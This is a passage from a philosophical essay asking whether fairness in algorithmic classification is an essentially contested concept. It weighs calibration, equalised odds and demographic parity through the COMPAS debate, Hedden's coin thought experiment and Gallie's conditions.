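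On Pennanen's account, the parties are disputing how to form a concept that is still unfinished. Each may be using a distinct concept, and the essentially contested concept is the wider category that includes all these rival uses. This removes the need for a shared core, but Pennanen concedes that it does not exclude disputes in which the parties are using different concepts, whereas Gallie had introduced the exemplar to exclude them. It also means that nobody can list essentially contested concepts in advance, because whether a concept qualifies depends on how people actually argue about it.

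## The case for each criterion

An essentially contested concept needs respectable arguments on every side, so whether fairness in classification qualifies depends partly on the strength of the arguments for the three criteria. Defenders of calibration start from what users can infer from a score, defenders of equalised odds from the people harmed by its errors, and defenders of demographic parity from doubts about the records that the other two criteria rely on.

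### Calibration

When risk scores are calibrated by race, a given score corresponds to the same chance of rearrest for defendants of every race, so a judge can interpret the score without knowing the defendant's race. If a score of 8 instead corresponded to an 80% chance for one group and a 60% chance for another, the judge would need to know the defendant's group to interpret it, and would have a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues warned in 2017 that scores like these would encourage judges to take race into account.

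The philosopher Brian Hedden gives the best-known defence of calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He tests eleven criteria by looking for a plainly fair algorithm and checking which criteria it violates. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. Hedden is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group, not unfairness to the group as a whole.

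In Hedden's example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random into room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coins will land heads, the algorithm uses that chance, the only relevant fact, as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above 50%, regardless of the room. It still makes mistakes, since nobody can foresee a toss, but no other algorithm has a better chance of being right.

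Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads (PPV) | 75% | 60% |

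The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, including equalised odds, demographic parity and predictive parity. It does so even though the base rates are equal, with half the coins in each room landing heads. Its predictions are wrong more often in room B because every coin there has close to a 50% chance of landing heads. The algorithm satisfies only calibration, since every score equals the frequency of heads among the people given that score. Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the other ten criteria, though he accepts that violating one of them may be evidence of some other unfairness.

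In 2018, the computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made a further argument, based on decision theory, for applying the same risk threshold to every group. A court that thinks a needless detention and a missed reoffender are equally bad should set its threshold at 50%. Suppose it raises the threshold for group A to 70% to lower that group's false positive rate. If ten members of the group each have a 60% risk of reoffending, the court now releases them. On average, this spares four people a needless detention but misses six who will reoffend, which is worse by the court's own standard. The court also still detains members of group B who have the same 60% risk.

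This argument assumes that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Long, another defender of calibration, thinks decision-makers should set different thresholds if errors harm one group more than another.

Long also argues that unequal false positive rates do not in themselves give anyone grounds for complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the reasoning in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. A harmless Black defendant whom a court has detained might complain that COMPAS wrongly flags a larger share of harmless Black defendants than of harmless white ones. Long answers that COMPAS would have given him the same score if he had been white and everything else about him the same. The difference in rates therefore gives him no reason to wish he were white, and so no grounds for complaint about the procedure.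 If nobody has such grounds, the difference doesn't make the procedure unfair.

Lippert-Rasmussen finds this argument forceful but thinks it works just as well against calibration. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones correctly, whatever their sex. Of the 194 men it declares qualified, 162 (84%) actually are, compared with 18 (27%) of the 66 women it declares qualified. The verdict "qualified" is much less reliable for women, yet a researcher who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected can't complain that he would have had a better chance as a woman, because the chance of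 a mistake in his favour would still have been 10%.

Defenders of calibration can reply that an employer who learned these figures would have a reason to prefer the men on the list. That is a good reason to want calibrated verdicts, but it doesn't show that the committee treated anyone unfairly. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that miscalibration may be unfair only when it doesn't reflect a difference in base rates.

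Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) raise a separate objection in *People are not coins*. The label on each of Hedden's coins records a fact about that coin, which somebody could discover by tossing it a thousand times. Nobody can release a defendant a thousand times, so tools like COMPAS estimate each person's risk from the behaviour of other people who resemble them. Several philosophers think this is wrong unless something justifies it, because it fails to treat the person as an individual. Viganò and colleagues suggest that the benefits may justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which equalised odds might ensure. They claim only that Hedden's coins can't rule out equalised odds as a requirement of fairness.

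A second version of Hedden's example avoids much of this objection. He imagines a tool that predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and gives everyone the right probability. He again assigns people to two rooms at random. The tool may violate the same ten criteria, but it's hard to see how it wrongs anyone because of their room. The groups may be a more important difference between his example and COMPAS. Being in room A has no effect on anyone's coin, whereas race affects how police, schools and employers treat people, and therefore the facts that a tool uses. Hedden acknowledges this difference, but he thinks one clear case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

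Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the outcome rate for a given score can differ between them. In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome rate is 80% for white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 67.5% for women, 92.5% for men and 70% for white women aged 20. Calibration by race does not determine which of these figures applies to Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have not agreed on a solution.

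A designer can't avoid choosing which groups matter by demanding calibration for every group. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves that only perfect prediction would achieve it. If one group contains everyone who will have the outcome and another contains everyone else, calibrated scores must be 100% for everyone in the first group and zero for everyone in the second. Equalised odds is also very hard to satisfy for every grouping, because everyone with the same outcome would need the same score. That would require either sorting people perfectly or giving everybody one score.

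The usual reply is to require calibration only for socially important groups, such as races and sexes. Some computer scientists go further and calibrate a tool for many overlapping groups, which can make its scores more accurate. Hu answers that an assurance about the average member of a group is little comfort to an individual, who may still have a misleading score. But if a tool is calibrated by race, a court at least knows that the tool's scores do not systematically overstate the risk for one race compared with another.

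But a calibrated tool can be very crude. Stewart notes that a tool satisfies the criterion if it assigns everyone their group's base rate. An innocent member of a group with a high base rate could reasonably object to this.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds rests on the idea that people who in fact behave alike should bear the same risk of error. People who will never reoffend gain little from learning that a tool's scores are accurate on average. They want to know how often it flags people like them by mistake. If it flags 40% of the harmless people in one group and 20% in another, harmless people in the first group are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, though they have behaved no differently.

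Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equalised odds, gave two practical arguments for it. The first is that perfect prediction always satisfies equalised odds, whereas it can violate demographic parity. The second is that equalised odds shifts the burden of poor data from the people being judged to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. Suppose a bank predicts repayment well for group A and badly for group B. With a single threshold, it may turn down many reliable borrowers in group B. If it has to meet equalised odds, it can't take full advantage of its better predictions for group A until it can predict equally well for group B.

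Until it does, the bank must make worse decisions about group A than it could. Some reliable borrowers in group A may lose loans without anyone in group B gaining one. Philosophers call this levelling down. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy mention it in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) as a common objection to theories that value equality for its own sake.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that equal predictive accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns how people act. Even a judge who knows what to believe still has to decide how many harmless people it is worth detaining to prevent one crime. The way people use a score also affects whether its errors seem unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if officials used COMPAS to offer beneficial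 services, a higher false positive rate for Black people would no longer seem to treat them unfairly. This change in use would not affect the scores' calibration.

Hellman thinks a court should weigh false positives against false negatives in the same way for every group, and she recommends comparing the ratio of the two across groups. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

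Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King reach a similar position from the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about the members of each group. Someone who detains many harmless Black people to avoid releasing a few dangerous ones, but releases many dangerous white people to avoid detaining a few harmless ones, seems to care less about harm to Black people. Babic and Johnson King also regard unequal ratios only as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

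Neither argument fully supports equalised odds. Two groups can have the same ratio of false positives to false negatives while one has far more of both. A supporter of a single threshold can also accept that fairness concerns action and still reply that one threshold already gives each kind of error the same weight in both groups. In Hedden's example, the threshold is 50% in both rooms, but the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B. The ratio can therefore differ between groups even when the decision-maker cares equally about everyone.

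The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equalised odds as a requirement of fairness because of what he calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so reliable people among them find it harder to show that they are reliable. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 100 people would repay a loan. In the richer neighbourhood 80 of them have a long credit history, and in the poorer one only 50 do. A bank that lends only to people with a long history will refuse 20 reliable borrowers in the richer neighbourhood and 50 in the poorer one. Its scores may be calibrated and its threshold the same for everyone, but it still refuses 30 more people in the poorer neighbourhood who would have repaid their loans just like the borrowers it accepted.

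The main objection to equalised odds is that a group's error rates depend on who is in the group. Suppose the police have arrested 100 harmless members of a group, and a tool flags 40 of them. The police then begin making arrests for trivial offences and bring in another 100 harmless people, none of whom the tool flags. The group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, even though the tool hasn't changed, the 40 people it wrongly flagged are no better off, and the police have made life worse for the group.

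The least risky person a court detains should be equally risky in every group, and comparing these marginal cases would show whether the court applies the same standard. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so a group with many borderline cases will usually have a higher error rate than a group with many clear ones, even if the court treats equally risky people alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. For the same reason, Long denies that a group's false positive rate is the risk of a false positive that any one member faces.

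One reply is that groups seldom have different distributions of risk by accident. Grant argues that the lack of good evidence about reliable people in a poor neighbourhood is part of their disadvantage, so a bank can't cite it as an innocent explanation for refusing them. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their reasons depend on the history of actual groups, so they can agree that nothing is wrong in Hedden's two rooms but still object to a similar pattern between races.

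The same history raises doubts about Long's comparison between a Black defendant and a white one who is otherwise identical. Some philosophers hold that race is socially constructed, so that being Black may partly consist in things like facing heavier policing. If they are right, we can't imagine changing a defendant's race while keeping his arrest record the same. Others think we can still isolate the effect of race by varying its signals, such as the names on job applications.

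These replies give a reason to equalise error rates between groups with a history of injustice, but not between just any two groups. They also leave open how bad each kind of error is. Weerts and colleagues imagine a tool that is equally accurate for two groups but makes only false positives in one and only false negatives in the other. If the two errors are equally harmful, neither group is worse off, yet the tool violates equalised odds.

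### Demographic parity

Demographic parity is the only one of the three criteria that ignores recorded outcomes. When the records are biased, a tool can satisfy calibration or equalised odds, as measured against those records, and still repeat the bias. Sometimes the records are accurate but describe the results of injustice, as when past discrimination has left women with less experience. Defenders of demographic parity argue that in cases like these, recorded differences between groups should not determine who gets what.

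Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, made the assumptions behind this argument explicit. They distinguish the qualities on which people would like to base a decision from the measurements that stand in for them. For example, a college might want students who persevere but have only applicants' answers to a survey. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so the designer of a selection system has to assume something about how they relate to the data. Friedler and colleagues describe two worldviews:

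- **What you see is what you get.** The data show people more or less as they are, so applicants who look alike in the data really are alike.
- **We're all equal.** The groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any large difference between them in the data comes from the way those data measure people.

The second worldview can also be a moral position. People may accept that the groups differ but think a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the causes of the difference, such as bad local schools, are outside anyone's control.

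Each worldview supports a different method. If the data describe people accurately, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar data similarly, though a yes-or-no decision can't do this perfectly because two almost identical applicants may fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal underneath, giving them similar results guarantees non-discrimination, meaning roughly that the process distorts the differences between groups little more than the differences within them. But if the groups do differ, the same method discriminates against the group that is better at the task, whose members, as a group, get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

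The arguments for demographic parity and for trusting the data therefore both rest on beliefs that the data alone can't confirm. Evidence of biased measurement helps only partly. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students. This casts doubt on the scores as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show that every group would do equally well on an unbiased test.

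In 2021 Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi extended the argument by examining what causes the differences between groups. As Weerts and colleagues explain, the three researchers distinguish people's innate potential from the abilities they develop, and those abilities from the measurements in the data. On this account, two situations can justify demographic parity. In the first, the groups have equal potential, but unjust circumstances have kept one of them from developing it. In the second, the groups have equal abilities, but biased measurements make one look worse. The argument does not support parity if the differences come from people's own free choices.

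Even when injustice causes the difference, parity can further harm the people who suffered the injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi recognised counterexamples to their account, and Weerts and colleagues discuss one about disease. Members of group A have a higher risk of a deadly disease because they lack access to nutritious food. Doctors use a tool to decide who receives preventive treatment, which has severe side effects. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in group A will develop the disease and 10 of every 100 in group B. If doctors must treat 15 of every 100 people in each group, at least five in group A will miss a treatment they need, and at least five in group B will suffer the side effects unnecessarily.

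Weerts and colleagues argue that demographic parity makes more sense when a positive decision benefits everyone who receives it, such as an invitation to an interview when all the applicants are good enough for the job. It makes less sense when the benefit depends on facts about the person, as with a loan, which helps a borrower who can repay it but harms one who can't.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised a more general objection in 2012, that a decision-maker can achieve parity and still treat individuals badly. An employer hostile to women could interview equal shares of men and women, but pick the best-qualified men and deliberately pick poorly qualified women. The well-qualified women would lose their chance, and the employer could later use the results as an excuse for not hiring women. Hardt, Price and Srebro observed that something similar can happen without malice, because an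 employer with little data about one group may choose almost at random within it.

Supporters of parity can answer that this shows only that parity isn't sufficient for fairness. The other two criteria aren't sufficient either. A tool can satisfy calibration by giving everyone the base rate of their group, and a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies equalised odds. Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should instead treat similar individuals similarly, which would rule out the hostile employer's scheme. But somebody has to decide who counts as similar, and the two worldviews can lead to different answers. If bad schooling has lowered one applicant's test score, she may be more similar to applicants with higher scores than to those with the same score.

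Hedden points out that many people reject demographic parity because even an all-knowing algorithm would violate it whenever base rates differed. He thinks such an algorithm would presumably not be unfair just because of that difference. If the difference in base rates comes from injustice, a supporter of parity can accept that the algorithm's predictions are correct and still deny that they should determine who gets a job or a loan.

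Hedden's other argument is harder to answer. If the unfairness is in society, he argues, the best remedy may be social too, such as reparations or changes to the tax system. He compares this with charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour. The charge takes a larger share of a poor driver's income, but a government can keep it and cut income tax for low earners, instead of trying to solve both traffic and inequality with one policy. Hedden accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that a company selling a prediction tool can't enact them. Changing the tool may then be the best option, but he denies that the tool was unfair to begin with.

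This separation is less convincing when the decision controls access to what people lack. A tax cut won't give women the work experience that past discrimination denied them, and they may never gain it if every employer selects for experience. Demographic parity would give more of them an interview, but Weerts and colleagues caution that an interview does not ensure equal treatment in the rest of the selection process.

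## Does fairness in classification meet Gallie's conditions?

Calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity are exact formulas, so none of them can itself be essentially contested. Gallie required an essentially contested concept to be open, and added that its proper use in one situation is no sure guide to its proper use in the next. A formula is applied the same way in every situation. Anyone who has each group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives can calculate the false positive rates, and if two people get different answers, at least one has made a mistake.

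People dispute whether a classifier that satisfies one of these formulas is fair. The concept that may be essentially contested is therefore that of a fair classifier, and the three criteria are rival accounts of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "algorithmic fairness" has no special moral meaning and simply refers to fairness where people use algorithms. If so, any general disagreement about fairness also applies to classifiers.

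A criterion can be either a conception of fairness or only a measure of it. Hedden treats calibration as part of what fairness requires, whereas Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a sign that something may be unfair, much as a high temperature is a sign of infection. Weerts and colleagues similarly distinguish using a criterion to examine a classifier from forcing the classifier to satisfy it. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Two people can recommend different measures and still agree about what fairness is, so only a dispute between conceptions is evidence for Gallie's thesis.

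### Who calls fairness essentially contested

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe fairness as essentially contested and treat this as a problem for measurement. They start from social scientists' distinction between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and the procedure for measuring it. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a construct. Income is a convenient measure of it, but a poor one for a wealthy artist with a low income. People who argue about a measure may disagree about the construct itself, or only about whether the measure captures it.

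Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS debate is about constructs, although it looks like a disagreement about measures. One side thinks a fair tool gives scores that mean the same for everyone, and the other thinks it makes comparable errors for everyone. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a disagreement about values, and object to conducting it in mathematical terms because that excludes the people the tools affect most. They also argue that similarity, quality, race and gender are essentially contested. A rule that employers must treat similar applicants similarly therefore replaces one contested idea with another.

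Jacobs (2021) adds in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that whoever chooses the measure is making a governance decision, often without acknowledging it. If officials label a system "fair" because it passes a narrow test, the label itself can help entrench unequal outcomes.

Jacobs and Wallach use "essentially contested" to mean that fairness has several theoretical understandings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. This definition is much weaker than Gallie's, and a radically confused concept would also satisfy it. If the right understanding varies with context, people who favour different ones may not be disagreeing. A judge who wants equal error rates in bail decisions and a doctor who wants calibrated scores for a screening test could both be right.

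Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, use "essentially contested" for concepts that have provoked constant debate about their proper use, even where people share some abstract understanding of them. This is close to the distinction between a concept and its conceptions. They cite a study of AI policy documents for the Council of Europe, which found that justice and fairness varied less between regions than any other principle. Governments readily agree that AI should be fair, but this leaves open what a fair system would be like.

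No published work appears to test the concept of a fair classifier against all seven of Gallie's conditions, so the verdicts below are original. They draw on the work of these authors, none of whom has endorsed them.

### The five defining conditions

**Appraisive.** Fairness meets this condition. People praise a classifier when they call it fair, and *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that companies selling hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits. Removing an unfairness from a classifier is an achievement, often a difficult one, even if fairness is only the absence of a wrong, like honesty in a cashier. *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* (van der Burg, 2016) also points out that writers have applied Gallie's theory to negative terms such as "injustice", which refer to an ideal by naming its violation.

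Fairness in classification is also **internally complex**. It may depend on how reliable a classifier's scores are, who suffers from its errors, who receives its benefits and how good its data are. Similarly, in Gallie's championship, every team needs at least a little of each skill. Each fairness criterion can be satisfied crudely, for example by giving everyone their group's base rate as a calibrated score. Even a supporter of the criterion has to appeal to something else to explain what is wrong with such a tool. This applies to Hedden too, although he denies that ten of his eleven criteria are requirements of fairness.

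**Variously describable.** Fairness in classification meets this condition more clearly than the other six. Leben (2020) links different sets of fairness metrics to competing principles based on intentions, compensation, desert, consent and consequences. Someone who puts desert first may want decisions to follow people's qualifications, while someone who puts compensation first may want them to offset past injustice. Neither ranking is absurd. The impossibility results even make some ranking unavoidable when base rates differ, whereas a bowler can at least try to be both fast and straight.

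**Open.** Fairness in classification is open enough to meet this condition, because new uses can change what a fair classifier is, as when a court starts using a risk score to offer people help rather than to detain them. Researchers who once devised tests for yes-or-no decisions now also have to judge systems that write text and create images. These systems are not strictly classifiers, so they show more about fairness in machine learning generally. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites a survey that identified 15 metrics for generated content. One type checks whether a system associates a word such as "engineer" with "he" more often than with "she".

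**Used aggressively and defensively.** Northpointe wrote its defence of COMPAS as a reply to ProPublica, and researchers who defend one criterion usually explain why they reject the others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says scholars often talk past one another because they haven't made clear what they think fairness requires. Outside research, many people who use the word may not know that rival criteria exist. Van der Burg thinks it is unrealistic to expect such awareness in ordinary debate, and requires only that people appeal to the concept when they argue. Researchers meet both Gallie's condition and van der Burg's weaker version, but the wider public meets only the weaker one.

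### "Treat like cases alike" as an exemplar

People could meet all five of these conditions while using one word for several different things. Gallie required a common exemplar to rule this out. One candidate is the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, which most people in the debate accept. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Naudts and Vedder quote, thought that justice and fairness combine this constant maxim with a varying criterion for deciding which cases are alike.

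The maxim, however, supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It could mean that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. The encyclopedia associates the first reading with equalised odds, which is a little loose because equalised odds compares people with the same outcome, not people who were equally likely to reoffend. But the maxim can cover that comparison too. Two defendants who do not reoffend are alike in an important respect, so perhaps they should face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. The maxim can even support demographic parity, if one believes that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter.

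Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, observe that "similar" can cover almost any disagreement about what fairness demands. We cannot use a maxim this flexible to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. Suppose some of the fans in Gallie's story had been watching skittles and the rest chess. They could all agree that the title should go to whoever plays best, but they would still need a separate title for each game.

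The maxim is also the wrong kind of thing to be an exemplar. Later teams in the championship could imitate the original team in many ways, but a four-word maxim offers nothing comparable to imitate.

It also doesn't cover everything that people call unfair. A defendant may object that a tool is inaccurate, or that nobody will explain his score, without comparing himself with anyone. Some philosophers would call these complaints about justice and reserve "fairness" for comparisons, but the parties disagree about that too. People also sometimes think it fair to ignore differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where every passenger's bag is scanned even though some passengers pose a greater risk.

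### The anti-discrimination tradition as an exemplar

The history of opposition to discrimination, with its campaigns, laws and court decisions, is a better candidate. Narayanan describes the algorithmic fairness movement in the United States as a coalition that includes civil rights groups, journalists, lawyers and computer scientists. The movement appealed to people partly because they could present its demands as enforcing existing anti-discrimination law in a new setting. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, traces concerns about fairness in machine learning to existing discrimination in society. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, assess the field's technical methods from the standpoint of anti-discrimination law.

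Unlike the maxim, this tradition has several features that people can weight differently. It opposes treating individuals differently because of their group, and defenders of calibration appeal to this concern. It also opposes rules that look neutral but in practice exclude a group. American law calls this effect disparate impact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it resembles demographic parity. Equalised odds is less directly connected to the tradition, but its supporters can appeal to the tradition's concern that innocent members of a minority should not bear more than their share of false suspicion. ProPublica and Northpointe both assumed that a racially biased tool would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how to test for bias.

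People also argue about who is faithful to the tradition. Narayanan recalls a warning from Solon Barocas in 2017 that many fairness interventions might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people recognised this. An opponent of affirmative action can say that the tradition's great achievement was to make employers judge individuals without regard to race. A supporter can answer that its aim was to end racial disadvantage, and that ignoring race may preserve that disadvantage. Evnine's comparison with heirs who dispute an inheritance fits this argument well.

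Gallie's exemplar condition fits the philosophical debate less well. A weather forecaster who had never heard of discrimination would still want calibrated forecasts, because they are more informative. Hedden's argument rests on a thought experiment about coins and rooms, so it should be just as convincing in a society with no history of racism. But Lazar and Stone think that a history of injustice can give people reasons to object to a model that would otherwise be acceptable. Gallie required all users of a concept to acknowledge its exemplar, whereas these philosophers disagree about whether the tradition has any authority over the question.

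There is also more than one anti-discrimination tradition, since countries have different laws and different histories of injustice. This is a smaller problem, because Gallie allowed for more than one tradition in art, and he thought that the vagueness of the democratic tradition did not reduce its influence.

The anti-discrimination tradition is therefore a good enough exemplar for the public and legal argument about classifiers, but not for the argument about what fairness requires in every case. Fairness would more easily meet a looser version of the condition. Van der Burg drops the exemplar and cites Waldron's suggestion that a common problem can hold a concept together instead. Here the problem might be how to sort people by prediction without wronging anyone because of their group. All the parties are trying to solve that problem, but this is weaker evidence of a single concept than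 a shared exemplar would be, because people can respond to the same problem by pursuing different goals.

### What the rivalry has produced since 2016

To meet the last condition, competition between the parties must plausibly have advanced the exemplar's achievement as far as circumstances allowed. The case is strongest for the theory of fairness. The COMPAS dispute led to the impossibility results within months, and later to work on how much inequality each compromise involves. It also gave researchers a reason to check ProPublica's data. Each side has made the other defend its position more carefully, so supporters of equalised odds now have to explain why unequal error rates are unfair rather than just point to them, and supporters of calibration have to explain why a result about coins should apply to racial groups.

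There is less evidence that the rivalry has made actual classifiers fairer. Narayanan credits the movement with several changes. Facebook modified its advert-targeting system, Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool because of gender bias, and police in the UK altered a risk assessment tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He believes none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, in some cases, legal action or the threat of it. But such pressure is different from competition between rival conceptions of fairness, since people could have objected to Amazon's tool whichever criterion they preferred.

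Narayanan judges that, overall, the movement has done very little to prevent harm from automated decisions. He knows of no company selling hiring tools that has let independent auditors check whether its products predict job performance, although audits for bias are now standard. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants on video, it gave the same video much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Checking for equal treatment would not necessarily expose a tool that doesn't work, because one that selected applicants at random would satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity.

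Green and Hu make a similar criticism of the COMPAS debate. Researchers concentrated on differences between Black and white defendants, so they tended to neglect the high error rate in both groups. By ProPublica's counts, the tool misclassified 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants. Reducing both figures would arguably have helped defendants more than any redistribution of the errors.

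The dispute over fair classification has plausibly improved the theory of fairness, but nobody has shown that it has improved practice as much as a different approach would have. The concept does meet Van der Burg's easier condition, which requires only that continued argument could help people understand an ideal and put it into practice.

Gallie did not require a concept to fit his conditions perfectly. The concept of a fair classifier fits them about as well as democracy does and less well than the Christian life does. Democracy also has a vague exemplar and gains uncertain benefits from competition. Essential contestedness is therefore a serious explanation of the dispute, but other explanations might be better. The dispute may be merely verbal, the parties may disagree about facts, one side may be mistaken, or they may all be arguing about the wrong thing.

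### A dispute about facts

Some disputes about fairness do depend on facts. Jacobs and Wallach discuss algorithms that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithms predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of them and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same predicted costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. This evidence was enough to show that cost was a bad measure of need, without anyone having to choose between calibration and equalised odds.

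Arrests may be a bad measure of crime for similar reasons. If better records showed that Black and white defendants reoffend equally often, a tool could in principle satisfy all three criteria at once.

ProPublica and Northpointe accepted the same arrest figures and still disagreed about bias, which is evidence against this diagnosis. The same question can also arise where outcomes are easier to record, as when a bank knows which borrowers repaid their loans. The factual diagnosis would gain support if people stopped disagreeing once they had better data, or if their choice of criterion depended mainly on what they believed about the police. The diagnosis may well be right about part of the argument over demographic parity, since the worldviews of Friedler and colleagues are partly beliefs about how accurately data describe people.

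### A mistake on one side

If Hedden's argument is sound, people who think fairness requires equalised odds are wrong. That alone would not refute Gallie, because reasonable people can be mistaken. But if the argument eventually persuaded nearly everyone, and they stayed persuaded, the dispute over fairness would be less like the dispute over democracy and more like a scientific dispute that took some time to settle.

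Hedden's argument has not yet produced agreement, but there is some common ground. Hellman, Babic and Johnson King treat unequal error ratios only as evidence of unfairness, which is compatible with Hedden's view. If supporters of equalised odds generally came to treat violations of it as a warning sign and not as proof of unfairness, the diagnosis that one side is mistaken would look much stronger. Hedden published in 2021, so the lack of agreement by 2026 is only weak evidence against his argument.

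### The wrong subject

Green and Hu deny that any of the statistical criteria is what fairness means. In their view, the theorems prove that certain statistics are incompatible, and anyone who calls this the impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They point out that a judge sentencing an offender has several aims, including deterrence, rehabilitation, just punishment and the prevention of further crimes. A risk score concerns only the last, so it may lead judges to give that aim more weight without anyone having decided that they should. Comparing the scores of different groups will not reveal whether this change in weight is fair.

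Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, hold that justice and fairness cannot be naturally formulated in purely predictive terms. Narayanan calls it a category error to look for fairness in an algorithm's statistical properties rather than in the whole decision-making system. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, proposes moving from formal to substantive fairness, arguing that an algorithm can satisfy a mathematical standard and still make oppression worse.

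Narayanan supports his view with research on what happens after a tool produces its scores. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed cities had. The researchers did not attribute the disparity to greater racial bias in the tool than in the judges' decisions. Comparing the tool's error rates could not have revealed this difference in how judges responded.

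In another study he cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants who pose such a risk. If they are right, a court that detains people based on COMPAS scores wrongs them, whichever criterion the scores satisfy.

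These arguments show that a fair classifier is not enough for a fair decision, but not that the classifier's own properties are irrelevant. Where judges follow the scores closely, the distribution of errors affects who goes to jail, and Narayanan still regards unequal error rates as a warning sign. Researchers could test the claim that the debate about criteria is about the wrong subject by changing which criterion a tool satisfies and following the people it affects. The claim would be right if this made little difference to how each group fared, while a new appeals procedure or better training for judges made a large difference.

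Even then, the dispute would shift rather than end. Green and Hu think judgements about fairness are always open to dispute, and they describe the pursuit of fairness as a continual process of social negotiation. Their view is closer to Gallie's than to the hope of a final definition.

### Contested at the second order

Van der Burg calls a concept second-order essentially contested if people reasonably disagree about whether it is essentially contested. His example is law. Some legal philosophers think nobody can understand law without reference to ideals such as legality or justice, which are open to endless interpretation. Legal positivists such as Hart think law can be defined in neutral terms, so for them the concept cannot be essentially contested.

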